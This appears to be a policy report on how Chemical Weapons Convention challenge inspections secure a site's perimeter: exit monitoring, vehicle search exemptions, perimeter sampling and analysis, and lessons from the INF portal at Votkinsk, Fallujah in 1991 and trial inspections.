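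In the United States, a Host Team of government officials receives and escorts the inspectors. The team also monitors the exits and gives the inspectors the information when they arrive, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), guidance for companies from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The 2004 edition adds that the team may use logs, photographs or video. It describes an inspection to which the facility has consented, and says that the terms of a warrant could change how the inspection runs.

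The federal regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, as current in April 2026, contain no rule on exit recording, but they do cover consent. The government can notify the site whenever it considers appropriate after hearing from the OPCW, and the site then has four hours to respond. If the site does not consent, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. Tucker adds that a site with several owners who all refuse requires a separate warrant for each.

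These steps can conflict with the treaty's timetable. If the notice reaches the company eight hours after the inspectors land and the company refuses four hours later, the government would have to start recording exits just as it began to seek a warrant. Officials could probably still count trucks from a public road, because they wouldn't have to enter the property. That works less well for a private dock, an airstrip or a gate at the end of a long private drive.

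Lacking a warrant might not excuse a state from recording vehicle exits. Part X lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches when it gives inspectors access, but paragraph 23 contains no such allowance for recording exits. The government therefore has good reason to notify the company early.

Company guards could also keep the log if the owner agreed, since Part X doesn't specify who must do the recording. They know the site's vehicles and are already at the gate. But if the company is the suspected violator, inspectors would have more reason to trust a log kept by government officials than one kept by the company's own employees. Consent is less of a problem at a US naval base because the commanding officer controls access.

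Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* has no express rule on recording exits before inspectors arrive either, but it gives the government stronger powers over a reluctant owner. A minister issues an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area they may inspect. Government escorts accompany the inspectors, and police officers can use reasonable force to help. The occupier can ask to see the authorisation but can't get a court to block or delay the inspection before it ends.

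Under the Act, anyone who without a reasonable excuse refuses a police officer's or escort's request to facilitate the inspection commits an offence punishable by a fine. The same applies to anyone who interferes with an instrument installed during the inspection. A guard who stopped an escort from putting a camera at the gate would probably commit an offence, because self-monitoring is part of the procedure the Act enforces.

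However, these powers depend on the minister's authorisation. The minister would have to issue it by hour 12 for the powers to help with the start of self-monitoring. The authorised area would also have to cover the places where people need to stand, so if the best view of the gate is from a neighbour's field, it should include that field. The minister can change the area later, for example when the two sides agree on a different perimeter.

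### Making the record harder to fake

A state that wanted inspectors to believe its record could put cameras in sealed housings, so that inspectors could later see whether anyone had opened them. The equipment list in the workshop's scenario includes fibre-optic and adhesive seals, which inspectors could use on the housings if they reached the site early. A seal protects the camera but doesn't prevent someone from parking a van in front of it or driving out through a gap in the fence.

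The state can reset a camera's clock, so the footage needs a more reliable time-stamp. Every hour, the state could compute a hash of the latest footage and send it to the inspectors at the airport. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. When the inspectors received the footage, they could compute the hash again and check that the two matched. To make sure the footage was not an old recording, they could phone the site with a random number, which a guard would hold up to the camera.

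Duplicate copies help for a similar reason. If the state sends the footage to the inspectors every hour, it gives up control of the record before it knows what they will find. The workshop report describes a comparable practice for photographs taken inside the site, where each side gets a copy. In 2002 the inspectors used instant film because the OPCW had excluded digital cameras from its approved equipment, considering digital images too easy to manipulate. Paragraph 24 nevertheless lets the inspected state submit any kind of video.

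Sending inspectors ahead is a more direct solution, because they would then keep the record instead of the state. The model mandate instructs the team to negotiate for this as soon as possible after landing. The workshop report recommends an advance team of one person per entrance plus one more, or five people for a site with four gates. Five people can start the monitoring but can't continue it for long, because keeping one person at each of four gates around the clock takes 12 people a day in eight-hour shifts.

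The inspected state can refuse and keep the advance team at the airport until the other inspectors land. It can also insist on examining every piece of equipment, which Tucker estimates could take four to six hours. The treaty permits most of these improvements but makes none of them compulsory:

| Measure | What the treaty allows now | What would need new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start recording at notification | The state may volunteer | A duty to start before the inspectors land |
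| Send footage or hashes to the airport | The state may volunteer | A duty to share the record before the inspectors reach the perimeter |
| Use the inspectors' sealed cameras | Possible if both sides agree and the cameras are approved equipment | A right to install them without the state's consent |
| Send inspectors ahead to the gates | Paragraph 24 provides for it, if the state agrees | A right to go there immediately |
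| Record number plates, loads and destinations | The state may include them | A required format |
| Hold vehicles until inspectors arrive | The state may do so under its own law | A ban on departures |

Recording exits from the moment of notification is the only one of these measures that could give inspectors a record of the hours before they land. If the state also took inspectors straight to the gates on arrival, a five-hour journey, there would be no unrecorded period, and the state's own record would have to cover only the 17 hours between notification and the inspectors reaching the gates. The state might not know the exact perimeter at first, but it could start with the main gates and add the others once it had the diagram.

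## Exit monitoring by the inspectors at the gates

The inspected state monitors departing vehicles until the inspectors reach the perimeter and take over. Part X calls this "securing the site", which means only exit monitoring. The inspectors can record every vehicle that leaves and search some of them. They have no right to lock a gate, and they may not search people, employees' private cars or anything that comes in.

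Monitoring begins as soon as the team arrives and may continue until the inspection ends. At an undeclared site, if every step takes as long as the treaty permits, the inspectors can monitor the gates for six and a half days.

According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the state's duty to record exits stops when the team's monitoring starts. On that reading, a state could switch off all its cameras once inspectors reached the first gate, unless the team had already agreed on a gate-by-gate handover.

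### Finding the exits and recording the traffic

Paragraph 26 of Part X, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists what the inspectors may do without the inspected state's agreement:

- identify the exits that vehicles can use
- keep traffic logs
- photograph and film the exits and the vehicles leaving through them
- go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there.

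The team has to find the exits first, because the gates on a site plan may not be the only ones. A disused rail siding, a jetty or a gap in the fence wide enough for a van would also be an exit. Part X doesn't prescribe a format for the logs, so the inspectors can note the time, registration, type of vehicle and visible load, and match each entry to a photograph. They must not document anything clearly unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, if staff at a naval base tow out a covered prototype, the inspectors can record that a vehicle left, but they may have to avoid photographing the prototype's design.

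Inspectors on the escorted tour watch the stretches between the gates, but only intermittently. If a pair takes an hour to walk a 4.4-kilometre boundary, they can see any one stretch for only a few minutes. A fixed post with a long view works better. In the workshop scenario that Tucker reproduces, the inspectors station people on a highway bridge overlooking the riverside fence.

Inspectors have to do all of this in the perimeter band, which is 50 metres wide. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour crosses the band in six seconds, so inspectors who want to look inside the truck need a guard or an escort to stop it.

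The inspectors can do more if the inspected state agrees. Paragraph 27 gives sensors, random selective access and sample analysis as examples. A sensor could be a beam that registers each vehicle passing through a little-used gate. According to the workshop report, inspectors would also seal some exits. Part X doesn't mention sealing, so this would need agreement too. An innocent state has good reason to consent, because nobody has to stand at a sealed gate.

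Random selective access at a gate means searching a number of vehicles picked by chance. Suppose that *N* trucks leave, *k* of them carry illegal cargo and the inspectors search *n*. The probability that they search at least one of the illegal loads is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the inspectors search 10 of 40 trucks, they have a 25% chance of finding a single illegal load, 59% of finding at least one of three and 78% of finding at least one of five. A state that has to move a lot of material is therefore much more likely to be caught than one that needs only a single trip. These figures assume that the inspectors choose after the trucks are loaded, for instance by rolling dice at the gate. If the state knows the choice in advance, it can put the illegal cargo in another truck.

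### Searching a departing vehicle

Paragraph 29 gives the inspectors the right to inspect "vehicular traffic exiting the site" on a managed access basis. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, American negotiators insisted on "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" to make clear that inspectors have no right to inspect each vehicle. They were concerned about national security and about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

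This is one government's interpretation, but the reference to managed access supports part of it, because the two sides have to negotiate how far each search goes. A state that refused all truck searches would be denying the inspectors a right that the paragraph plainly gives, but it could more easily justify refusing the search of one particular truck, even if that truck was the most important one to search. The model mandate in the workshop scenario therefore instructs the team to "negotiate for" the inspection of cargo bays rather than demand it.

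When the state refuses full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle isn't being used for purposes related to the suspected violation. It can use the same methods it uses inside the site, such as lifting part of a cover, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector.

Suppose a military truck is leaving with a secret radar under a tarpaulin. The inspectors are supposed to start with the least intrusive method they consider adequate, so they might go through these steps:

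1. They read the cargo manifest and compare it with the truck's weight.
2. A single inspector looks through the rear doors while the radar stays covered.
3. The driver lifts the tarpaulin at the corners, to show that there are no drums or shells underneath.
4. If the state agrees, the inspectors wipe the truck bed and test the sample only for listed chemicals.

The state can stop at any of these steps if it has made every reasonable effort. Part X doesn't require the truck to wait until the inspectors are satisfied. If the truck leaves, they can record the refusal, registration and time in their report, but they won't know what was under the tarpaulin.

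### Who and what is exempt

Paragraph 30 exempts from inspection people and vehicles entering the site, and people and "personal passenger vehicles" leaving it. It doesn't mention recording, and paragraph 26 lets the team log and film exit traffic in general, so the inspectors can still write down the registration of every private car that leaves.

| | Can inspectors log and film it? | Can they search it? |
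|---|---|---|
| Commercial, government or military vehicle leaving | Yes | Yes, under managed access |
| Employee's own car leaving | Yes | No |
| Person leaving | No express right | No |
| Vehicle or person entering | No express right | No |

Part X doesn't define a personal passenger vehicle. The United States understands the term to include cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles owned by individuals, and to exclude commercial, government and military vehicles. On that understanding, the exemption depends on who owns the vehicle, not how much it can carry. Inspectors may inspect a 200-litre drum in a company van, but not the same drum in an employee's own pickup. It's unclear whether a leased car is exempt. Part X doesn't mention bags either, so a state could argue that a suitcase shares the exemption of the person carrying it.

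The exemption for incoming vehicles weakens the search of outgoing ones. If a tanker arrives unexamined and leaves half full, the inspectors can't tell from the tanker alone whether it delivered half a load or picked up half a load. They would need the site's own weighbridge records. A site could also bring in cleaning chemicals or harmless replacement equipment without inspectors checking the trucks.

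### A shift change at a chemical plant

Tucker briefly describes a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant during which dozens of vehicles left at a shift change. The inspectors couldn't inspect them all, so they concentrated on large trucks carrying drums and on tankers containing chemicals.

The choice was sensible because those vehicles could carry the most. Random selection works better for similar vehicles than for a mix of tankers and family cars. The choice also reflected how long searches take. If 60 vehicles leave within 20 minutes and each search takes five minutes, one team can search only four of them. Searching all 60 would take five hours.

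Paragraph 31 would not allow that, because exit monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the facility's normal operation. The paragraph doesn't define "unreasonably". Holding a whole shift for five hours would almost certainly be unreasonable, but stopping a delivery truck for ten minutes probably wouldn't. The inspectors and their hosts have to settle the cases in between at the gate, and the hosts at a plant with a busy dispatch yard can object to a search that those at a quiet warehouse would have to accept.

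The trial is weak evidence of how well exit monitoring works. The workshop report gives no date, place or exact number of vehicles, and it doesn't mention anyone trying to smuggle something past the inspectors. The trial therefore shows how a team sets its priorities under pressure, but not how often it would catch a violator. It does suggest that the exemptions are only part of the problem, because even with a right to search every car, the inspectors would have had to let most cars leave unsearched.

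### Whether the exemptions are justified

The main argument for exempting people and their cars is that the people themselves are not accused. A technician driving home from a private plant may know nothing about the suspicion. Searching the car could expose medicines, letters or political leaflets to officials of a government that may be unfriendly to the car's owner.

American law also makes such searches difficult. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* presents the exemption as a way to deal with the Fourth Amendment. If a separate warrant were needed for each driver who refused, as it is for each site owner who refuses, a car park with 200 cars could require 200 warrants before the end of the shift.

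The exemption also makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A company can let inspectors search its own trucks, but it can't consent to searches of vehicles that belong to the people who park there. If a challenge inspection meant searching the whole workforce every evening for a week, more companies would probably refuse entry and make the government go to court.

The argument against exempting personal cars is that, as the workshop report notes, nothing would prevent a site from using them to remove incriminating documents and other evidence. A guilty state can also choose the drivers, so it can give the batch records to a willing security officer instead of having to persuade a reluctant technician.

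How much the exemption matters depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A site would need 100 trips to move 10 tonnes of a chemical at 100 kilograms per car, and the inspectors could log and film all of them. A reactor vessel wouldn't fit in a car. But one car could carry out laboratory notebooks, a computer drive or a flask of nerve agent in a single trip. The exemption is therefore an acceptable way to protect privacy when inspectors are watching for a stockpile, but a serious gap when the case depends on papers and samples.

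Random checks of private cars would only partly close the gap. If the inspectors could search 6 of the 60 departing cars, they would have a 10% chance of stopping a single courier and a 19% chance of stopping at least one of two couriers. That might deter a driver who feared prison, but probably not a state that could send another car the next day. A better compromise would be to open only private vehicles big enough to carry a drum or a piece of production equipment. This would cover the employee's pickup and leave most commuters alone, but member states would have to agree to it, because paragraph 30 doesn't allow it now.

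### Looking for missiles at Votkinsk and Magna

A limit based on size has a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The treaty used portal monitoring, in which a permanent team checks everything above a set size that leaves a declared plant. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah.

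The American inspectors knew the size of what they were looking for because the two governments had exchanged the dimensions of their missiles. The SS-20 was about 16 metres long, and even its largest stage wouldn't fit in a car or a small van, so the inspectors could ignore most of the traffic and concentrate on railcars and long trucks. For the same reason, they didn't need to search employees' pockets or read anyone's papers.

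Private cars therefore passed, regardless of owner, because they were too small to hold the banned item, and a violator would have gained nothing by registering a vehicle in another name. The size limit protected privacy and still let inspectors catch the banned item. No size limit could do both in a chemical inspection, because the evidence ranges from a tanker of precursor down to a wipe sample or a page of notes.

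Inspectors at Votkinsk couldn't identify every missile by size alone. The factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20 from outside. The missiles also left in closed canisters, so the Americans installed an X-ray system that could image the contents of large containers without opening them. This was practical because only a few shipments needed it and the two missiles had known differences. An X-ray of a chemical drum shows that it contains liquid, but not whether the liquid is a pesticide or a nerve agent.

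Portal monitoring also had advantages that a challenge inspection can't have. Its inspectors had thirteen years to learn a factory's normal traffic, while a challenge team has days. Stationing thirty people at a single plant would take nearly a third of the OPCW's inspectors. The INF arrangement was also reciprocal, so each government tolerated foreign inspectors at its gate in return for a post at the other's, whereas a state facing a challenge inspection gets no such return. Reciprocity of this kind is typical of bilateral treaties, which used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of the cases that Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted, compared with about half for multilateral treaties.

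A permanent portal covers only the plant where it stands. The inspectors at Votkinsk could establish that no SS-20 left through that gate, but a missile built at a secret factory elsewhere would not have passed through it. Challenge inspections exist largely to reach such undeclared sites, which have no portal.

### Trucks leaving the compound at Fallujah

Events in Iraq in June 1991 show what inspectors can learn by watching trucks they can't stop. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Joint teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a UN Special Commission were looking for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes with magnets. On 23 and 25 June, the Iraqi military kept the inspectors out of parts of one site. On 28 June, they tried to inspect another,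 a military compound at Fallujah.

According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), issued the same day, the Iraqi military refused to let the team into the site. The acting chief inspector asked that no transport or equipment move before the inspection, but the Iraqis ignored the request. When members of the team tried to photograph loaded vehicles leaving the site, soldiers fired into the air.

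Rolf Ekeus, the head of the Special Commission, told the press that while the inspectors were waiting for permission to enter, they saw vehicles inside the compound loaded with the objects they wanted to inspect (Los Angeles Times, 1991). *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad*, a report of the same day, quotes him as saying that the trucks then drove out from the southern end of the facility, where the team photographed them, and that the Iraqis tried to seize the cameras. If the inspectors had watched only the entrance where they were negotiating, they might have missed the convoy. This risk is the practical argument for the escorted tour in Part X.

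The photographs could establish that loaded trucks left while Iraq was refusing entry. The team could also identify the loads, which were visible and large enough to recognise. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) later published a picture of inspectors checking the "huge magnet poles" of the calutron programme. The evidence was more damaging to Iraq because its representative had assured the Security Council two days earlier that his government was cooperating with all UN missions.

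The photographs couldn't show where the trucks went or everything they carried. Several days later, inspectors examined one truck from the convoy and found nothing suspicious on it, according to a caption in the UN's *Field Coverage*. By then, inspecting the truck could no longer show whether someone had unloaded enrichment equipment from it or it had never carried any.

The equipment was later seized and destroyed under international supervision, according to the UN chronology of the Special Commission's work. This took a good deal of political pressure. The Security Council evidently wanted inspectors to have more than the right to take pictures. On the evening of 28 June, it sent the heads of the IAEA and the Special Commission to Baghdad, together with the UN's top disarmament official. According to the chronology, their report of 5 July contains an Iraqi undertaking to let inspectors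 stop and search moving vehicles.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can search departing trucks, but they can't insist that nothing move before they enter, as the team at Fallujah tried to do. Their photographs would also usually prove less than the Fallujah team's, because a calutron magnet on an open truck is recognisable from a distance, while a picture of a closed chemical tanker shows only that a tanker left.

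## Samples and instruments at the perimeter

Exit monitoring covers what leaves the site in vehicles. Meanwhile, other inspectors can look for signs of what has been happening inside by checking for chemicals that have escaped through the air, the ground or the drains. Part X calls this work "perimeter activities". A positive sample can be strong evidence of a violation, but a careful plant may leave no trace outside its fence, so a clean sample is weak evidence of innocence.

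### What inspectors may do before entry

Paragraphs 35 to 37 of Part X, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, give the inspection team the right to use approved monitoring instruments and to take wipe, air, soil or effluent (liquid waste) samples. The team can start as soon as it reaches the alternative or final perimeter and continue until the inspection ends. Any other activity needs the inspected state's agreement.

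Inspectors can take soil from beside a gate without permission, but under exit monitoring they need the state's agreement to analyse a sample from a truck leaving through that gate.

Paragraph 37 also limits where and how they work:

- They must stay within the 50-metre perimeter band.
- They must point directional instruments inward, which protects neighbours whom nobody has accused.
- They may enter a building in the band only if the inspected state agrees.

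At a declared facility, the inspected state can choose to run the band inside the boundary, outside it or on both sides.

The width of the band matters most for effluent. If a factory's drain runs underground and empties into a river 300 metres away, the inspectors have no right to sample it there. They need a manhole within the band or the state's consent. An alternative perimeter can cause the same problem if it encloses a ditch that lay in the band around the requested perimeter.

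The treaty is less clear about who takes perimeter samples. Part II of the Verification Annex (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *General Rules of Verification*) requires the inspected state's representatives to take samples while the inspectors watch, unless the two sides agree otherwise in advance. Part X gives the inspection team the right to take perimeter samples, and it takes precedence where the two parts differ. Inspectors can therefore argue that they may take these samples themselves.

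Inspectors may bring only equipment on an approved list, and the state can check it at the airport. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) includes binoculars, night-vision scopes and hand-held detectors for chemical weapons agents. The detectors test the air around the person holding them. The list includes no instrument for identifying a vapour cloud from a distance, so inspectors at the perimeter learn little about the air inside the site unless the wind carries it to them. At an AI site, instruments pointed into the site could be more useful than soil samples, because computing gives off heat but leaves no residue.

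### From a jar of soil to a finding

Suppose the inspectors want to test the soil in a ditch below a suspect laboratory. A poster from the OPCW laboratory, which dates from about 2014, describes the usual procedure:

1. **Collection.** The team takes about 250 grams of soil. For water the usual amount is 250 millilitres.
2. **Splitting.** It divides the sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected state, two are for analysis on site and five are kept for laboratories elsewhere.
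3. **Extraction.** A chemist uses a solvent to draw the chemicals of interest out of the soil.
4. **Gas chromatography.** The chemist injects the extract into a machine that vaporises it and sends it through a long, thin tube. Different compounds take different times to come out, which separates the mixture.
5. **Mass spectrometry.** A second part of the machine breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, works much like a fingerprint.
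6. **Comparison.** Software compares the spectra with a library of known ones. It can also separate the spectra of two compounds that came out of the tube at nearly the same time.

The combined technique, called GC-MS, usually detects chemicals at concentrations of around one part per million. A match is more convincing if the compound also leaves the tube at the expected time, because two compounds with similar spectra may travel through it at different speeds.

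The result also depends on the chain of custody, the record of who held each portion of the sample from collection to analysis. Without it, the inspected state could claim that somebody had contaminated or swapped the sample. Part II lets that state watch the analysis on site and keep part of every sample, so it can repeat the test itself. If the inspectors consider analysis elsewhere necessary, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must examine the sample. Using two laboratories makes an analytical mistake less likely, but their agreement doesn't establish how a chemical got into the sample.

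### Five to seven samples

According to Tucker, the Technical Secretariat estimated that a team can realistically collect and analyse five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection: two environmental samples (soil or wipes), two or three liquid samples, and one or two waste water samples. If the team took both environmental samples from the soil around a 4.4-kilometre perimeter, it would have one for every 2.2 kilometres. The estimate doesn't divide the samples between the perimeter and the site, so a sample taken at the fence may leave one fewer for the buildings.

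The workshop report advises inspectors to sample only where they are most likely to learn something. Outside a chemical plant, that probably means a drain or the low ground below a loading area, rather than evenly spaced points along the fence.

The inspectors also have little time for sampling. The laboratory takes four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test. According to the workshop report, results should be ready before the team leaves if it takes its samples at least 48 hours before the end of the inspection. That leaves the inspectors the first 36 of their 84 hours inside to decide what to sample. If they sample later, they may have to ask for more time or send the samples to a laboratory elsewhere.

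Inspectors can have results from perimeter samples before they enter the site. If the team arrives at hour 36, sets up its laboratory in six hours and needs 48 more for the analysis, it has results by hour 90. If the state uses its full 108 hours before granting access, the inspectors have 18 hours to plan around those results. They might learn, for example, which drain to trace back to its building. If the state lets them in immediately, they lose this advantage but can sample in much better places.

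The laboratory also needs a suitable room. The 2010 equipment list requires most instruments to work between −25°C and 45°C, but requires the GC-MS to work only between 5°C and 30°C. The inspected state must provide working space, though the inspectors can't insist on using a particular building in the band.

### What lasts in soil and water

An air sample contains only what is drifting past when the inspectors take it. Flowing waste water mostly reflects recent discharges, while soil and drain sediment can hold a chemical for longer. Many weapons agents don't last long in any of these. Sarin, for example, evaporates and reacts with water, so little of it may remain in damp soil after a few days.

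Chemists therefore also look for breakdown products, the compounds that an agent turns into. Timperley and Forman, in a review for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, list the main ones for the chemicals in the treaty's schedules. A few well-known examples show why some are better evidence than others:

| Chemical released | What may remain | Innocent source of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid | Some flame retardants also break down into methylphosphonic acid |
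| VX | Ethyl methylphosphonic acid, then methylphosphonic acid | Same |
| Sulphur mustard | Thiodiglycol | Manufacture of inks and dyes |
| Chlorine | Chloride | Salt, which is almost everywhere |

Methylphosphonic acid is durable because water doesn't easily break the bond between its phosphorus and carbon atoms. But both sarin and VX break down into this acid, so finding it indicates a family of chemicals rather than a single agent. The intermediate compound each agent forms first is more specific but doesn't last as long.

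These acids also don't vaporise easily, so a chemist has to convert them into other compounds before GC-MS can detect them. That extra step makes these acids, which are some of the most durable traces, among the slowest to analyse.

### What a clean or positive result means

A perimeter sample can reveal secret production only if the chemical escapes from closed equipment, gets past any filters and reaches the band. It or a breakdown product must survive until the inspectors arrive, and they must sample the right spot. The concentration must be high enough to detect, and the software must be able to recognise the compound.

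A test can miss a chemical because it is too dilute. If a plant discharges 1,000 cubic metres of waste water a day and the instrument can detect one part per million, the plant could release almost a kilogram of the chemical every day and stay below that limit. A plant that keeps its waste in tanks may discharge nothing to test.

A clean result should change an inspector's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose inspectors initially think a site is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that perimeter samples would test positive at 15% of guilty sites and, through error or coincidence, at 1% of innocent ones. A clean result then lowers the probability of guilt only from 50% to 46%, while a positive result raises it to 94%.

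A positive result still needs explaining, because the chemical may have come from a neighbouring factory, an old spill or a legal product. Inspectors can check for a neighbour's pollution by sampling a stream above and below the site, but that uses both of the waste-water samples they are allowed. The OPCW laboratory describes false positives and impurities from industrial processes as its biggest challenge, because a mistaken accusation could have serious political consequences.

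A positive perimeter sample is most useful as a reason to inspect a particular building more closely. If the inspectors then find the same chemical in a reactor there, it is much harder to argue that the chemical at the perimeter came from a neighbouring site.

### Blinding software

A full GC-MS analysis can reveal trade secrets, because it may show the solvents, by-products and unfinished compounds of a company's process. The OPCW therefore required inspectors to use "blinding" software, which hides part of the result. The 2010 equipment list still requires instruments to be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection and to report only whether scheduled chemicals are present or absent.

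Tucker describes five levels of blinding, which the inspectors negotiate with the inspected state. At the highest level, the machine shows only whether a chemical from Schedule 1, the most dangerous list, is present. The chemist can't see which chemical it is or whether its spectrum matches the library's exactly, and may not know whether the machine is working properly.

On that description, the highest level could also cause inspectors to miss the traces that last longest. The breakdown products of sarin, VX and mustard in the table above belong to Schedule 2, so soil that once contained sarin but now holds only its breakdown products would give a "no". Part X mentions a milder restriction that still lets inspectors test for chemicals on all three schedules or their breakdown products. Inspectors would do well to insist on at least that level of testing.

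The team can't easily change a machine's blinding level once it has been set. If the inspectors accept heavy blinding to get the first soil sample analysed quickly, they may have to use the same level when they test a reactor, unless they brought a second machine.

The workshop report suggests that inspectors instead offer to do every analysis in front of the inspected state's representatives. This would reassure the state that nobody was secretly copying data, but the inspectors would still see the full result and could remember a valuable detail. A partial remedy is to leave the data behind, and the 2010 list requires that, where applicable, inspectors can remove any detachable instrument parts that retain chemicals or information. The case for blinding seems weak for soil from outside the fence, where a company has already lost control of whatever it discharged, but it is stronger for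 samples taken straight from a production line.

### What has changed since 2002

The clearest improvement is in the reference library. The OPCW's January 2026 version contains data for tandem and high-resolution mass spectrometry. Tandem instruments select a fragment and break it up again, while high-resolution ones measure masses more precisely. Both can help a chemist pick out a trace of a compound in dirty soil. However, the smaller on-site library contains only ordinary mass spectra and the times at which compounds leave the tube, so the improvement mainly helps off-site laboratories.

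The library also covers the Novichok agents, which the blinding software of 2002 would not have reported because they were not yet on the schedules. It now has data on some unscheduled chemicals, but inspectors can use this data only if the inspected state agrees. A state that made a new agent outside the schedules could still refuse.

Hand-held instruments offer the most obvious gain in speed. A 2026 OPCW course teaches the use of portable infrared and Raman spectrometers for "rapid identification". These identify a chemical by how it absorbs or scatters light. They work best on a visible quantity, so they suit a leaking drum better than traces in a ditch. The 2010 list includes an infrared spectrometer but doesn't name a Raman instrument, so a state could have grounds to object to one.

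Recent purchases have been modest. The OPCW's April 2025 equipment notice, *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties*, announced an extension that improves a hand-held agent detector. The August 2025 notice added binoculars, a digital camera and bags for the GC-MS preparation kit. The OPCW had excluded digital cameras in 2002. The April 2026 notice added a magnifying glass, a head lamp and an Apple AirTag, but no new analytical instrument. A state can refuse any item it had no chance to examine beforehand.

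In December 2024, ten people practised setting up and running the mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic, according to the OPCW's July 2025 readiness update. The update does not include sample capacity, so it is unclear whether a team could now handle more than the five to seven samples estimated in 2002.

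## What trial inspections showed about securing large sites

No real challenge inspection has yet taken place, so the evidence on how the perimeter rules would work comes from exercises: national trials that began before the treaty was finished, OPCW training, and a fictional case that experts worked through in 2002. These exercises are most informative about staffing. Watching the exits of a large site around the clock can take more than half of a 30-person team, but most trials had about ten people. The exercises are much less informative about whether inspectors would catch someone removing evidence.

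### British practice inspections at government sites

Britain was the first country to try out challenge inspections, a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). It ran six practice inspections at government-owned facilities over two years. The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a paper for the negotiators in Geneva, analysed the results.

The government wanted to know whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting legitimate secrets, particularly at sensitive sites. It also wanted lessons for the negotiations. The first aim reflects the perspective of a host preparing for an inspection rather than an inspector trying to catch a violator.

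At a 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited, John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the lessons of trials at government sites for hosts and inspectors. He told hosts that no building is too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led. He told inspectors to visit only areas of concern, stay alert to evasion and not let the use of equipment dominate the inspection. None of his lessons deals with gates, vehicles or the site boundary.

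In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had orders to collect intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. The hosts were protecting secrets, but they weren't trying to get illegal material out of the site.

### The trials that followed

Other governments soon ran their own trials. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) listed ten reports on trial challenge inspections that year, including the British one, and the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) listed seven more. West Germany, the Netherlands and France all contributed, and the sites included both factories and military installations:

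| Country | Date of report | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | February 1990 | Artillery depot |
| East Germany | 1990 | Chemical plant |
| United Kingdom | July 1990 | Six government facilities |
| Czechoslovakia | July 1990 | A chemical facility and a military facility, in separate reports |
| United Kingdom | June 1991 | Civil chemical plants |
| Germany | August 1991 | Large chemical plant |

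Some trials were joint. Canada worked with the Netherlands, Germany with Britain (twice) and Poland with the Soviet Union. A joint trial can be more realistic than a national one because visiting inspectors don't already know the host's weapons, paperwork and habits.

These early trials took place before the perimeter rules were finished, so they tested earlier versions, some of which gave inspectors wider powers at the gate. The Conference on Disarmament dates Spain's report on its trial challenge inspection to 5 June 1992, 17 days before the committee's chairman circulated the draft containing the complete rules.

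### A Soviet artillery depot

In the Soviet trial, the team divided its work between the perimeter and the buildings. From 15 to 20 May 1989, 20 people, including observers, inspected an artillery depot that had never held chemical weapons. The team was relatively large because its members also had to organise the trial. A Soviet paper in the Conference on Disarmament's *Informe de la Conferencia de Desarme* (1990) describes the site as about 3 square kilometres of wooded, uneven ground with a 7-kilometre perimeter. The depot had about 100 buildings and structures, with room for more than 1,000 railway wagonloads.

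After an hour's meeting with the depot's managers and 15 minutes on safety, the leader split the team into four groups. One read the records, another inspected buildings and a third interviewed staff. The fourth kept watch outside the perimeter and inspected vehicles entering and leaving. The finished treaty, however, doesn't let inspectors search incoming vehicles.

The paper doesn't give the size of each group. If the groups were equal, the vehicle group had five people. Split into three shifts, that would have left one or two on duty at a time for 7 kilometres of boundary. That might be enough to check trucks at a single gate, but not to watch a fence through woodland as well.

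The inspectors visited about a tenth of the depot's installations. If they had picked 10 of 100 buildings at random, they would have had a 10% chance of finding weapons hidden in one building and a 42% chance if the weapons were spread over five. They improved their odds by looking for clues, such as air-purification systems, decontamination equipment, extra security or gaps in the records.

The inspectors also used records and interviews to look for storehouses from which someone might have removed equipment just before they arrived. This usefully supplements exit monitoring because it can reveal removals made before anyone was watching the gates.

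The team concluded that the depot contained no chemical weapons. The Soviet paper acknowledges that the inspectors could reach this conclusion without opening any shells because they already knew the types of Soviet chemical weapon, which foreign inspectors would not have known. The managers also knew the inspection's purpose and date in advance, although the paper states that they made no preparations at the depot.

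The finding came from the storehouses. Exit monitoring alone could not have produced it, because monitoring the gates cannot detect illegal shells that stay inside the depot.

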